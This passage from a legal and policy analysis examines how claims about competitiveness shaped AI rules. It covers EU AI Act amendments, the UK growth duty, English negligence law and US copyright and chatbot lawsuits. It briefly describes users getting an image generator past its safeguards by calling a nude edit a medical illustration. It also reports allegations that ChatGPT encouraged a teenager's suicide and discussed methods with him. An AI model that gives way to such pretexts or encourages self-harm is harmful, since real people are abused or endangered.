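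This pattern suggests that the competitiveness argument had limited weight on its own. Companies can fill in a database entry or train their employees without any standard, so missing standards gave no reason to abolish registration or staff training. The Commission's case for abolishing those duties rested mainly on lower costs, and the legislators mostly refused. Cost and missing standards were both reasons to postpone the start dates, and the legislators agreed to a delay. Some delay would very likely have happened without Draghi's report. His influence is easier to see in the Commission's attempt to remove the other duties and in its decision to package all the changes as simplification.

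Relief for larger companies is the exception, because missing standards did not help it pass. The AI Act already let small and medium-sized companies, those with fewer than 250 staff, use simpler documents and face lower maximum fines. The amendments extend this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap it is now the lower of the two, so the maximum for a company with 600 staff and a turnover of €100 million falls from €15 million to €3 million.

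The data protection authorities were concerned about relief that depends on the number of employees, because AI can spread widely and act autonomously (Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed “Digital Omnibus on AI” Regulation* (2026)). Their concern is reasonable, since a company with 600 staff can rank applicants for millions of jobs, and the harm from a biased ranking doesn't depend on how many people the company employs. The simpler documents may do little harm, because the AI Act still requires providers of every size to manage quality as rigorously as compliance demands, but the lower fine clearly softens the Act.

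### A new ban and the duties that stayed on schedule

The Council and the Parliament each added the ban on "nudification" to the Commission's proposal in March 2026, after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, videos and audio of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. It applies from 2 December 2026. Breaches of the AI Act's bans carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

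A provider breaks the ban if its system exists to make such material. It also breaks the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to produce such material without making significant technical changes to it. Suppose a general image generator refuses to undress a woman in a photograph, but does so whenever the user calls the picture a medical illustration. If users keep reporting this and the provider does nothing, it is probably in breach. The legislators list possible safeguards, such as filters, refusal training and abuse detection, and expect them to match the state of the art.

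The US Federal Trade Commission took nearly the opposite view when it cancelled the Rytr order, requiring proof that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, what its customers were doing. The European ban requires providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse, so they gain nothing by not checking what their users make. The companies that would have to pay for safeguards were largely the ones the omnibus was supposed to relieve, yet the ban passed in the same vote. Legislators seem to have given more weight to identifiable victims and a recent scandal than to the cost.

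The amendments also did not change the duties that matter most to frontier developers. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document them. For the most powerful models, which the AI Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 calculations, developers must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. Many of the companies that have only disclosure duties in California therefore have a duty to reduce risk in the EU. The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, which may now inspect companies that build systems on their own models and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate.

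### Does a later date change the duty?

The delay leaves the wording of the high-risk duties unchanged but exempts more systems from them. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. The original Act contained this exemption too, and the data protection authorities had objected to the idea as early as 2021 (Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*). By moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027, the legislators extended the exemption to sixteen more months of new products.

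Suppose a developer launches its ranking software in October 2026, and the applicant in Rotterdam is rejected in March 2027. Under the original timetable, the developer would have had to check its data for bias before the launch. Now it has no such duty under the AI Act, and it does not acquire one in December 2027. The legislators confirmed that once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it may go on selling others of the same type and model. So if the design stays the same, the delay has the effect of a repeal for this software, and the developer can sell it to new employers in 2032 without ever doing the check.

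How many products the exemption covers depends on what counts as a significant change, since most software companies update their products constantly. A developer that replaces the underlying model would probably lose the exemption, while one that only fixes bugs would probably keep it. The rule gives companies an incentive to launch before the deadline and then leave ageing systems unchanged, even when a better model would treat applicants more fairly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems do not change.

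The later date also weakens the new Product Liability Directive. Under that directive, a judge presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm, and the AI Act's requirements would probably count. If a hospital pump's AI component misjudges a dose in 2029, the patient's options would depend on when the pump reached the market. If it was launched after the duties began, the patient could point to a missing risk assessment under the AI Act and make the manufacturer prove that the pump was safe. If it was launched in early 2028, before the duties began, the patient would have no breach of the AI Act to point to and would have to rely on medical device law or prove the defect another way.

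The duties could also change again before they start. The Commission is reviewing the combined effect of all the EU's digital rules, and its consultation closed in March 2026. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid further delays, which is partly why they chose fixed dates. But Colorado's legislature also set a new date for its duty of reasonable care, then repealed the duty seven weeks before that date.

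## The United Kingdom: regulators with a duty to promote growth

Unlike the EU and Colorado, which softened AI duties that lawmakers had already written, the United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its regulators apply existing law on data protection, product safety, employment and online safety to AI, as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains. Since 2017 the law has also required most of them to consider economic growth when they use their powers, which makes the growth version of the competitiveness argument part of their legal duties.

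### What the growth duty requires

Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* requires regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting ..." when they use their powers. In doing so, they must consider the importance of acting only when needed and in a proportionate way. According to the Act's explanatory notes, an earlier review had found that regulators tended to treat growth as less important than their other statutory duties.

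In English law, a duty to "have regard" to something requires a decision-maker to consider it genuinely, but not to reach a particular result. The decision-maker normally chooses how much weight to give it, and a court intervenes only if the decision-maker ignored it or struck an irrational balance. A company that thinks a regulator failed to consider growth can therefore ask a judge to cancel the decision, but the regulator may then make the same decision again with better reasons. The law firm Ashfords, in *The regulators' growth duty*, expected companies to try such challenges.

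The growth duty binds dozens of regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety, and the regulators of medicines and personal data. In May 2024 ministers extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators, according to the official page on the *Growth Duty*. The duty applies when regulators set standards, give guidance and enforce rules, but not when they conduct court proceedings, as the law firm Bates Wells explains. The main financial regulators have a separate, secondary objective to support the country's growth and international competitiveness. That objective is closer to the rivalry version of the argument.

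Parliament approved the current guidance in April 2024, according to the Department for Business and Trade. The guidance tells regulators that the duty "does not legitimise non-compliance". The *Draft growth duty statutory guidance* says the duty's purpose is not to pursue growth "at the expense of necessary protections", and a minister gave MPs the same assurance (Hansard, 2024). There is also an economic reason to enforce the rules, because a company that ignores them can undercut competitors that pay to comply.

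An earlier draft, which Ashfords quotes, had a different emphasis, warning that fines, bad publicity and orders to stop operating can be "particularly damaging to growth" and telling regulators to consider the likely effect on the business before acting. The two passages are compatible, because a regulator can find that a company broke the law and still choose a milder response. So if the growth duty softens safety duties, it probably does so through enforcement rather than through changes to the wording of the safety law.

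### One decision about a robot arm

Suppose a warehouse in Coventry uses an AI-controlled robot arm to stack crates. The arm is supposed to stop when its cameras detect someone nearby, but the software fails to recognise a kneeling worker, and the arm bruises her shoulder. An HSE inspector then visits the warehouse.

The inspector first asks whether the employer broke the law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means employers can omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The growth duty does not change this test, because it applies to the regulator, not the employer.

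The inspector can then give advice, issue an improvement notice that sets a deadline, or issue a prohibition notice that stops an activity with a risk of serious injury. An arm that lifts crates could kill someone, so she chooses a prohibition notice. She could close the whole warehouse or only forbid the company to run the arm while anyone is within its reach. The narrower notice protects workers equally well and lets the business continue, so the growth duty favours it. But HSE's own enforcement policy already required proportionate action, and she would very likely have chosen the narrower notice anyway.

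The growth duty would matter more if the company asked to keep the arm running at half speed, with people nearby, while the developer retrains the software. That would be cheaper than stopping the arm but less safe. The guidance leaves the inspector to judge whether stopping is a "necessary" protection, and her answer may depend on whether her superiors report to ministers on growth or only on injuries.

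The growth duty can influence general guidance more than individual inspections. HSE has promised to publish guidance on how safety law applies to AI, robotics and autonomous systems, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). If HSE accepts cameras as a substitute for a fence in that guidance, the decision will affect every warehouse with a robot arm, and HSE will have made it without a specific injury to prompt caution.

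### What regulators say they changed

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, asked regulators in summer 2025 what they had done differently because of the growth duty. Of the 56 that answered, 40 (71 per cent) reported a change, according to its report *Regulating for growth* (2026).

| Action taken because of the duty | Share of the 40 regulators |
|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board level | 60% |
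| Changed governance arrangements | 38% |
| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% |
| Started a new activity | 35% |
| Trained staff | 35% |
| Reported publicly on the duty | 33% |
| Set up a new team | 15% |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% |
| Stopped an activity | 8% |

Thirteen per cent of 40 is five regulators, about one in eleven of all those that answered. Regulators had a reason to exaggerate, since ministers now review their performance on growth, so the low figure is fairly convincing. It may still understate the duty's effect, because new decision-making criteria can change many later decisions that nobody attributes to the duty. Regulators also told the auditors that the duty had helped to shift their culture towards growth.

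Some of the changes did not lower protection. The energy regulator said the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. The data protection regulator launched an online tool that writes privacy notices for small businesses. The tool saved them an estimated £2.93 million in a year, and their customers still get the notices.

The auditors did not check the regulators' answers, and the government has little evidence of its own. The business department did not monitor the duty between 2017 and 2023. When it asked for voluntary reports in 2024, 18 of 60 regulators replied. It has no definite list of the regulators the duty covers, and eight that it counts as covered say they are not. The National Audit Office could not say whether the duty had affected growth. It also did not measure whether anyone was less safe, which would have required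 comparing enforcement before and after 2017.

### The Regulating for Growth Bill

In May 2026 the government announced a bill to strengthen the duty. By early December it had not published the bill's text or introduced the bill in Parliament, so the content is known only from official descriptions. The fullest description is in the government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026).

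| Subject | Growth duty now | Bill as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of growth | Regulators have regard to it | Leading regulators, including HSE, get a "clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth" |
| Safety and other core duties | Growth does not excuse non-compliance | Growth must not undermine them |
| Ministers' role | General guidance | Also "strategic steers" that define growth for each regulator |
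| Reports on the duty | Voluntary | Required |
| Relaxing other laws | No power to do so | Temporary changes for approved trials, which can become permanent |

Ministers have been able to require reports since 2016 but have never done so, so that part of the bill may add little. The change in weight could matter much more, depending on the wording. The notes say regulators should "prioritise growth" and also "continue to prioritise their core duties", but an inspector cannot put both first when they conflict. If the final text keeps the words "have regard", she could still stop the robot arm and explain why. If it obliges her to promote growth unless safety would suffer significantly, the company could challenge her notice in court by arguing that the risk was too small.

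The trial powers would let the government suspend or change certain laws inside regulatory sandboxes. Under the government's guidance, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), officials identify a law that blocks a new product, legislate for a sandbox, and choose from the companies that apply. Regulators watch the tests and can stop them. If the results are good, the government can propose legislation to make the change permanent. A planned AI Growth Lab would bring several regulators together to run sandboxes for AI products.

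A sandbox has an advantage over the softening of duties in Colorado or the EU, because it produces evidence before the change applies to everyone. But a small trial can miss a rare danger. Suppose a robot arm without a fence would seriously injure someone once in every 100,000 working hours. Ten arms working 40 hours a week for six months would run for about 10,400 hours, so the trial would have a 90 per cent chance of ending without a serious injury. If ministers then let 500 warehouses install one arm each, about ten people a year would be seriously injured. Counting near misses during the trial would reveal the danger much sooner. The government promises strict safeguards and clear responsibilities, but it has not said who would compensate a worker injured in a trial.

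The government argues for the bill by warning that the US, China, Singapore and Canada are moving faster and that the UK risks "ceding technological leadership". Its best evidence is that nearly 750,000 scans waited more than four weeks for a report in the past year, and that a four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around ten per cent. If AI can read scans safely, a rule that slows its approval also leads to deaths. The government's claim that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups are considering moving abroad because of "regulatory complexity and capital constraints" is weaker evidence, because lighter regulation would not help those who lack capital.

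Critics disagree about whether the bill does too much or too little. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, found in June that the departments in charge had no "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026). In *Taming Leviathan*, a King's College London paper, Kingman and Vadera (2026) want the government to cap the cost of obeying rules, not just the paperwork. In its commentary *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, the think tank Long Finance doubts that ministerial steers will make regulators adapt much faster, because adapting often requires an Act of Parliament.

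From the other side, *Fair rules fair growth*, by Roche, Clay and colleagues, proposes replacing the growth duty with a "Fair Growth Duty" that also covers health, safer streets and climate goals. The workplace safety magazine Hazards objects that Labour has adopted a Conservative policy whose supporters had promoted it as a way to influence HSE's enforcement. The survey suggests that these critics have little evidence so far. Their concern about the bill is more reasonable, because it would add ministerial instructions to a duty that regulators have mostly been free to interpret.

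### The AI bill that did not arrive

Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim but included no bill to achieve it. Ministers planned to require companies to submit their largest models for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that already tests models by agreement with developers.

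The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the AI bill to align with the new Trump administration, and that they feared making the UK less attractive to AI companies. That month the UK also declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. In June 2025 the newspaper reported a second delay, because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, now wanted a wider bill that also covered copyright, over which the government had been fighting the House of Lords. This reason had more to do with legislative tactics than with competition. The wider bill was due in the next session of Parliament, but when that session opened in May 2026, the government's list of bills included the Regulating for Growth Bill and no AI bill (Parallel Parliament (2026) and UK Parliament reproduce the list).

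By September 2026 the official line had softened a little. A spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. He told the BBC that the UK risked regulating and then losing "access to the frontier models", according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

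This competitiveness argument is unusual because it treats the UK mainly as a customer. Reynolds claimed that American developers would stop selling to Britain, not that British ones would fall behind, so the argument depends on whether American companies would give up British customers to avoid a test. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, and the main American companies still sell there, although some have launched products later than elsewhere. But the UK is a smaller market, so a threat to leave is more believable. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

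The Guardian reported a second fear among officials, which Constantin repeats. Developers voluntarily give the AI Security Institute early access to American models, and a new regulator might end that arrangement. This fear is more plausible than the first. A company could comply with a British law by handing over a model shortly before its British launch instead of sharing it months earlier. The law could require early access, but only to models that the company intends to sell in the UK.

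Reynolds also said that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). But testing before release could reduce some risks without removing all of them. In the week before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for such testing to become the norm.

The government's conduct weakens the argument. In October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are. A power to test is less burdensome than a duty to test every model, but if American companies are ready to withdraw from Britain, the clause might also give them a reason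 to. It could become a stricter safety duty than anything in the delayed bill, without the publicity of an AI law.

The competitiveness argument probably had more effect in the UK than in Colorado or the EU, where lawmakers had practical objections to the duty itself. The copyright dispute could have delayed a British bill by a year, but it does not explain why ministers had not introduced one by the end of 2026. The evidence comes from interviews and press reports, because a government does not have to give formal reasons for a bill it never introduces.

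### Negligence and the Compensation Act 2006

The growth duty does not bind courts, but judges in England and Wales have had a comparable power since 2006. In claims for negligence or breach of statutory duty, section 1 of the Compensation Act allows a judge deciding whether the defendant should have taken a precaution to consider whether requiring it might prevent "a desirable activity" or discourage people from taking part in it.

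Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 has had little effect, because judges already considered whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), a young man broke his neck diving into a shallow lake in a public park. The House of Lords rejected his claim, partly because closing the beaches would have denied everyone else a harmless pleasure. The 2006 Act was meant to confirm this reasoning without changing the standard of care.

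Later cases show the section's limits. In *Hopps v Mott MacDonald* (2009), an engineer injured by a roadside bomb in Iraq lost his claim that his employers should have given him an armoured vehicle, and the judge took into account the value of rebuilding the country. But in *Scout Association v Barnes* (2010), a boy hurt in a game played in the dark won his claim. Scouting was valuable, but turning off the lights added danger mainly for excitement. The judges asked what the particular risk contributed and gave the defendant no credit for the general worth of its activity.

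In AI cases, that approach leaves less room for the competitiveness argument than the Hangzhou court did. The Chinese judges used the industry's needs to choose between fault and strict liability for every chatbot. An English judge applying section 1 would consider one precaution at a time. If the patient on the blood thinner sued in England, the company could argue that having a pharmacist check every answer would end a useful service, and the judge would probably agree. The company could hardly argue the same about a warning to ask a pharmacist about drug combinations.

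The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted in January 2026 on a draft about liability for AI harms. Its statements do not bind courts, though judges have followed earlier ones. The draft treats existing negligence law as flexible enough to deal with AI. An AI system has no legal personality, so the claimant has to find a person or company that was careless. A business is automatically liable for an employee's mistakes but not for its AI's, because the AI cannot itself commit a wrong. A professional can be liable for relying on AI carelessly and, in some circumstances, for failing to use it.

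The taskforce wanted to reduce legal uncertainty that might put businesses off using AI. This is also a growth argument, but it clarifies duties without reducing them. The draft confirms that the patient can sue and that he must prove fault. He has one advantage over the job applicant in Rotterdam, because English courts routinely order both sides to disclose relevant documents, including those that hurt their case. He could therefore expect to see the company's tests on drug combinations.

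The UK also has strict liability for defective products, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software that people use online. The Law Commission, the official body for law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025. Until Parliament or a court settles the question, a patient in London will probably have to prove that the chatbot company was careless. A patient in Dublin may not have to, if the chatbot reached the market after 9 December 2026 and Ireland has put the new EU directive into its own law.

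## US judges and the argument that liability would stop the technology

English judges deciding a negligence claim may consider whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. AI companies have asked American judges to consider whether liability would stop the technology altogether. The clearest examples come from copyright cases over the books and articles that companies copied to train their models.

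Copyright cases show how judges react when a company tells them that losing would halt an industry, although copyright protects authors' income rather than people's safety. Copyright law also gives judges an unusual opening to accept the argument, because its main defence, fair use, excuses some copying without permission. To decide whether fair use applies, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed judges to count the public benefits of the copying as part of the last factor.

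### Kadrey v. Meta: "ridiculous"

Thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from online pirate libraries and using them to train its Llama language models. Meta argued that making it pay would badly harm the public interest. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California took this to mean that a ruling against Meta would stop the development of such models. He called the idea "ridiculous" in his introduction and "nonsense" later in the opinion.

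He reasoned that a company whose fair use defence fails can keep copying if it gets permission, which usually means paying for a licence. Meta could afford to pay. It expected between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years, and its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. That $100 million would be 3 to 5 per cent of the revenue Meta expected from generative AI in 2025 alone.

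Meta replied that a market for licences could not develop. When it tried to buy them, it found that publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training. Individual authors held that right, and no organisation could sell it on their behalf. Chhabria expected publishers to acquire the rights and license books in bulk once developers could not use them for free. If developers instead trained on books that are out of copyright, he added, that would show that they needed copyrighted books less than they claimed.

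Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) objects that Chhabria was not concerned about whether a licensing market could develop, despite evidence that the cost and logistics would be prohibitive. The objection is fair, since his forecast was partly a guess. But at least one large technology company had already signed a training licence with a major publisher, and high transaction costs are a reason to expect AI to become more expensive, not to expect its development to stop.

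Chhabria accepted that companies might "move somewhat more slowly or make somewhat less money". That answers the claim that AI development would halt, but not an argument about a race with another country, in which even a modest loss of speed matters. He came closest to addressing the national interest when he suggested that copying for a nonprofit purpose, such as national security or medical research, might be fair even if it did some harm to authors' sales. That would protect copying for those purposes, but not the industry as a whole.

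Meta won anyway, because these authors had offered no meaningful evidence of the harm Chhabria thought most serious, that AI models would flood the market with competing books. Public benefit counted slightly in Meta's favour, because training on books probably helps Llama create new writing. He gave little weight to Llama's other uses, such as helping people with their taxes, because they have little to do with copyright's purpose. Since Meta won, his remarks about licensing were unnecessary to the result, and other judges need not follow them.

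### Bartz v. Anthropic: the same claim, left undecided

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup had faced a similar claim from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) in the Northern District of California. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed ones. It argued that licences would cost more to negotiate than they were worth, so it would stop dealing with authors or stop developing the technology.

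Alsup found that the evidence could support either side on whether a market for licences could develop, so at that stage he had to assume that the authors were right and that it could. He held that this made no difference, because copyright law does not entitle authors to sell permission for a fair use. Chhabria agreed on that point, because if the unpaid licence fee counted as harm, every author would suffer harm in every fair use case.

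Unlike Chhabria, Alsup did not weigh public benefits as part of the market factor. He ruled that training was fair use because it was highly "transformative", which in copyright law means that the copy serves a new purpose. But in his conclusion he called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes", referring to its importance to the world. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and a judge who does so may favour an industry without discussing its needs.

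Despite his enthusiasm, the judge found no justification for the pirated library "except for Anthropic's pocketbook and convenience" and ordered a trial on damages. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* reports that Anthropic settled in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion, and that the settlement covers only its past use of pirated works.

That payment is the closest thing to a test of Anthropic's warning. The very large copyright payment did not stop the technology, and a year later government lawyers were citing Claude's work on protein design as an example of how AI speeds up science. But it was a single payment by a well-funded company, so it shows little about how permanent licence fees would affect a start-up.

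### Ross Intelligence and the national interest

A start-up did close in the third major case. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote training material from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters sued. Ross blamed the cost of the lawsuit when it shut down in early 2021, four years before any judge ruled against it. AI legal search continued after Ross closed, and Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes.

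The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, rejected Ross's fair use defence in 2025. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* reports that he recognised the public benefit of access to the law but found that it was not enough to establish fair use.

On appeal, Ross first argued that its use of the headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). In March 2026 it told the judges that fair use was "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)). In June its lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, that the ruling against Ross "brings into question the core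 technology of the AI revolution".

The government then made much the same argument in the lawsuits by the New York Times and others against OpenAI, where the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) on 1 September. The law professor Matthew Sag explains that the government may file such a statement without the court's permission, but usually does so sparingly. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes that the statement is only advisory and appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases.

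The department argued that rules which make AI much harder to develop in the United States threaten national security and help foreign adversaries. It took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible, and it did not make the claim Chhabria had ridiculed, that paid licences would destroy the industry. It relied instead on the loss of speed that he had conceded, writing that paid licences would "at least hamper innovation" and leave American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property.

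The rivalry argument is stronger for copyright than it was for most of the safety duties in Colorado or the EU. Those duties cover anyone who sells the product locally, but American copyright law generally does not apply to copying done abroad. A developer that trains its model in another country could therefore sell it in the US without paying American authors for the training. But the department gave no estimate of the cost or the delay, and its reasoning would also justify dropping almost any American rule that some rival country ignores.

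The department also pointed out that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees. This is a better argument for companies like Ross than any about foreign adversaries. But a legislature could address the problem by setting low standard fees for small developers, without making all training free.

The department discusses the national interest mostly in its opening pages, where it explains why it cares about the case. In its fair use analysis, it raises the subject only briefly, when it lists intelligence work among the public benefits of language models. That benefit would carry little weight on Chhabria's reading of *Oracle*, because analysing facts for the military has nothing to do with creative expression. Edward Lee (2025), a law professor whose later article the department cites, took a broader view at a Senate hearing in July 2025. He said it was important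 to weigh the country's interest in AI innovation, and urged both courts and legislators to be cautious.

Ross sent the statement to the appeal judges within days (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States’ Statement of Interest*, 2026), and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence. The judges ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though she acknowledged that on Ross's account it seemed to be about the future of legal AI. Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, to compete directly with Westlaw.

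The Third Circuit's decision for Thomson Reuters against Ross was the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Writing for an alliance of copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should also worry companies sued over generative AI. The facts limit that argument, because Ross's tool only returned passages from existing opinions. The government's statement concerned models that write new text, so the ruling did not reject its position on them. The case against OpenAI was approaching summary judgment in September. It is also in a different circuit, where judges may find the Ross opinion persuasive but do not have to follow it.

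Four days before the Ross ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in another AI case, this one involving national security, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had challenged a decision by the Department of War under a law on the security of government supply chains. Earlier in the case, the judges had been unwilling to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Congress had given that decision to a government official, and the judges asked only whether he had exceeded his powers. No statute gives officials similar power to decide when a company may copy a book or who pays for an injury.

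### A chatbot as a product: Garcia v. Character Technologies

The same argument has had even less success in cases where people say that AI harmed them. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. It also warned that liability would hold back the young generative AI industry, the argument that persuaded the Hangzhou court when it classified a chatbot as a service.

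In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Strict liability for defects in Florida applies only to products, so she also had to decide whether the app was one. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, as the EU's Court of Justice refused to do with the newspaper's horseradish tip. Conway therefore let Garcia bring product claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not about the ideas expressed in it.

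Garcia could also sue for negligence. Under Florida law, a person whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty of care, and Conway found that releasing the app to the public could have created such a risk. Her reasons did not include the effect on the industry.

A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. The distinction between design and ideas makes it harder for some injured people to sue. If the patient on the blood thinner sued in Florida, the company would say that he was complaining about an idea, namely that ibuprofen was safe for him. He would have a better case if he complained that the chatbot had no check for dangerous drug combinations, which is a matter of design.

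### The later chatbot suits

In January 2026, before Garcia's claims reached a jury, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The families received compensation sooner than a trial would have allowed, but no appeal court reviewed Conway's view that a chatbot app can be a product.

OpenAI faced similar claims in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued it in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. Seven more suits over suicides and severe delusions followed in California that November. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent and forbade bypassing its safeguards, and that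 ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

These defences concern one user and one product, and do not depend on whether the United States has rivals in AI. OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to choose them, because misuse and causation can defeat a claim. America's lead over China has no bearing on whether a chatbot was defective, and raising it would be risky before a jury that has just heard about a child's death. Companies that believe the competitiveness argument have more to gain by making it to a legislature.

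### xAI's suit over training data

xAI, which challenged Colorado's duty of reasonable care in April 2026, had sued California four months earlier over a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that publication would destroy the value of its trade secrets, force it to speak against its will, and subject it to vague requirements. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. It had described its supposed secrets too generally for him to tell whether the law would expose any.

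xAI's fear was that other AI companies would copy its methods, and a foreign rival could read a published summary as easily as an American one. The harm that xAI alleged was therefore partly a competitiveness argument. But American law already has a category for it, the trade secret, and a company that relies on that category has to prove what the secret is and what disclosure would cost. A general warning about American leadership would have skipped both steps.

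### Why judges seldom weigh industrial policy openly

American judges decide cases on the evidence the parties present. Chhabria could dismiss Meta's warning with some confidence because the record included Meta's revenue forecasts and licensing negotiations. To decide whether licence fees would let China overtake the United States, he would have needed evidence about Chinese developers' costs and likely progress, which the parties to an author's lawsuit have little reason to collect.

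A judge who excused an AI company from liability also could not create a fund for its victims or set an end date for the protection. Congress did create a fund when it shielded vaccine makers from ordinary lawsuits in 1986, using a tax on vaccines to compensate injured children. Without a fund, the injured person would bear the loss, as Harvey Losee did when the boiler landed on his property.

Trial judges also have to apply the tests that legislatures and higher courts have set, and these rarely include an industry's importance to the country. If courts made an exception for AI because it is young and valuable, the makers of drones, batteries and new drugs could ask for the same treatment.

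Judges therefore tend to leave such choices to legislatures, whichever side asks. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), opponents of a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium warned the Supreme Court about the dangers of genetic research. The Court replied that this was "a matter of high policy" for the legislative process. In the OpenAI case, the Justice Department made the same point against the authors, arguing that rewriting copyright for a new technology is "best left to the People and their elected representatives". But that reasoning applies equally to the government's request. Congress has not exempted AI training from copyright on national security grounds, and it can do so if the country needs it.

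Some judges openly weigh the burden on business, usually when they decide whether a duty of care exists. California's courts consider, among other things, how a duty would affect the defendant and the community. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman who had caught Covid-19 from her husband sued his employer for failing to protect its workers. The state's Supreme Court accepted that her infection was foreseeable but held that the employer owed her no duty, largely because of the burden such claims would place on businesses and courts.

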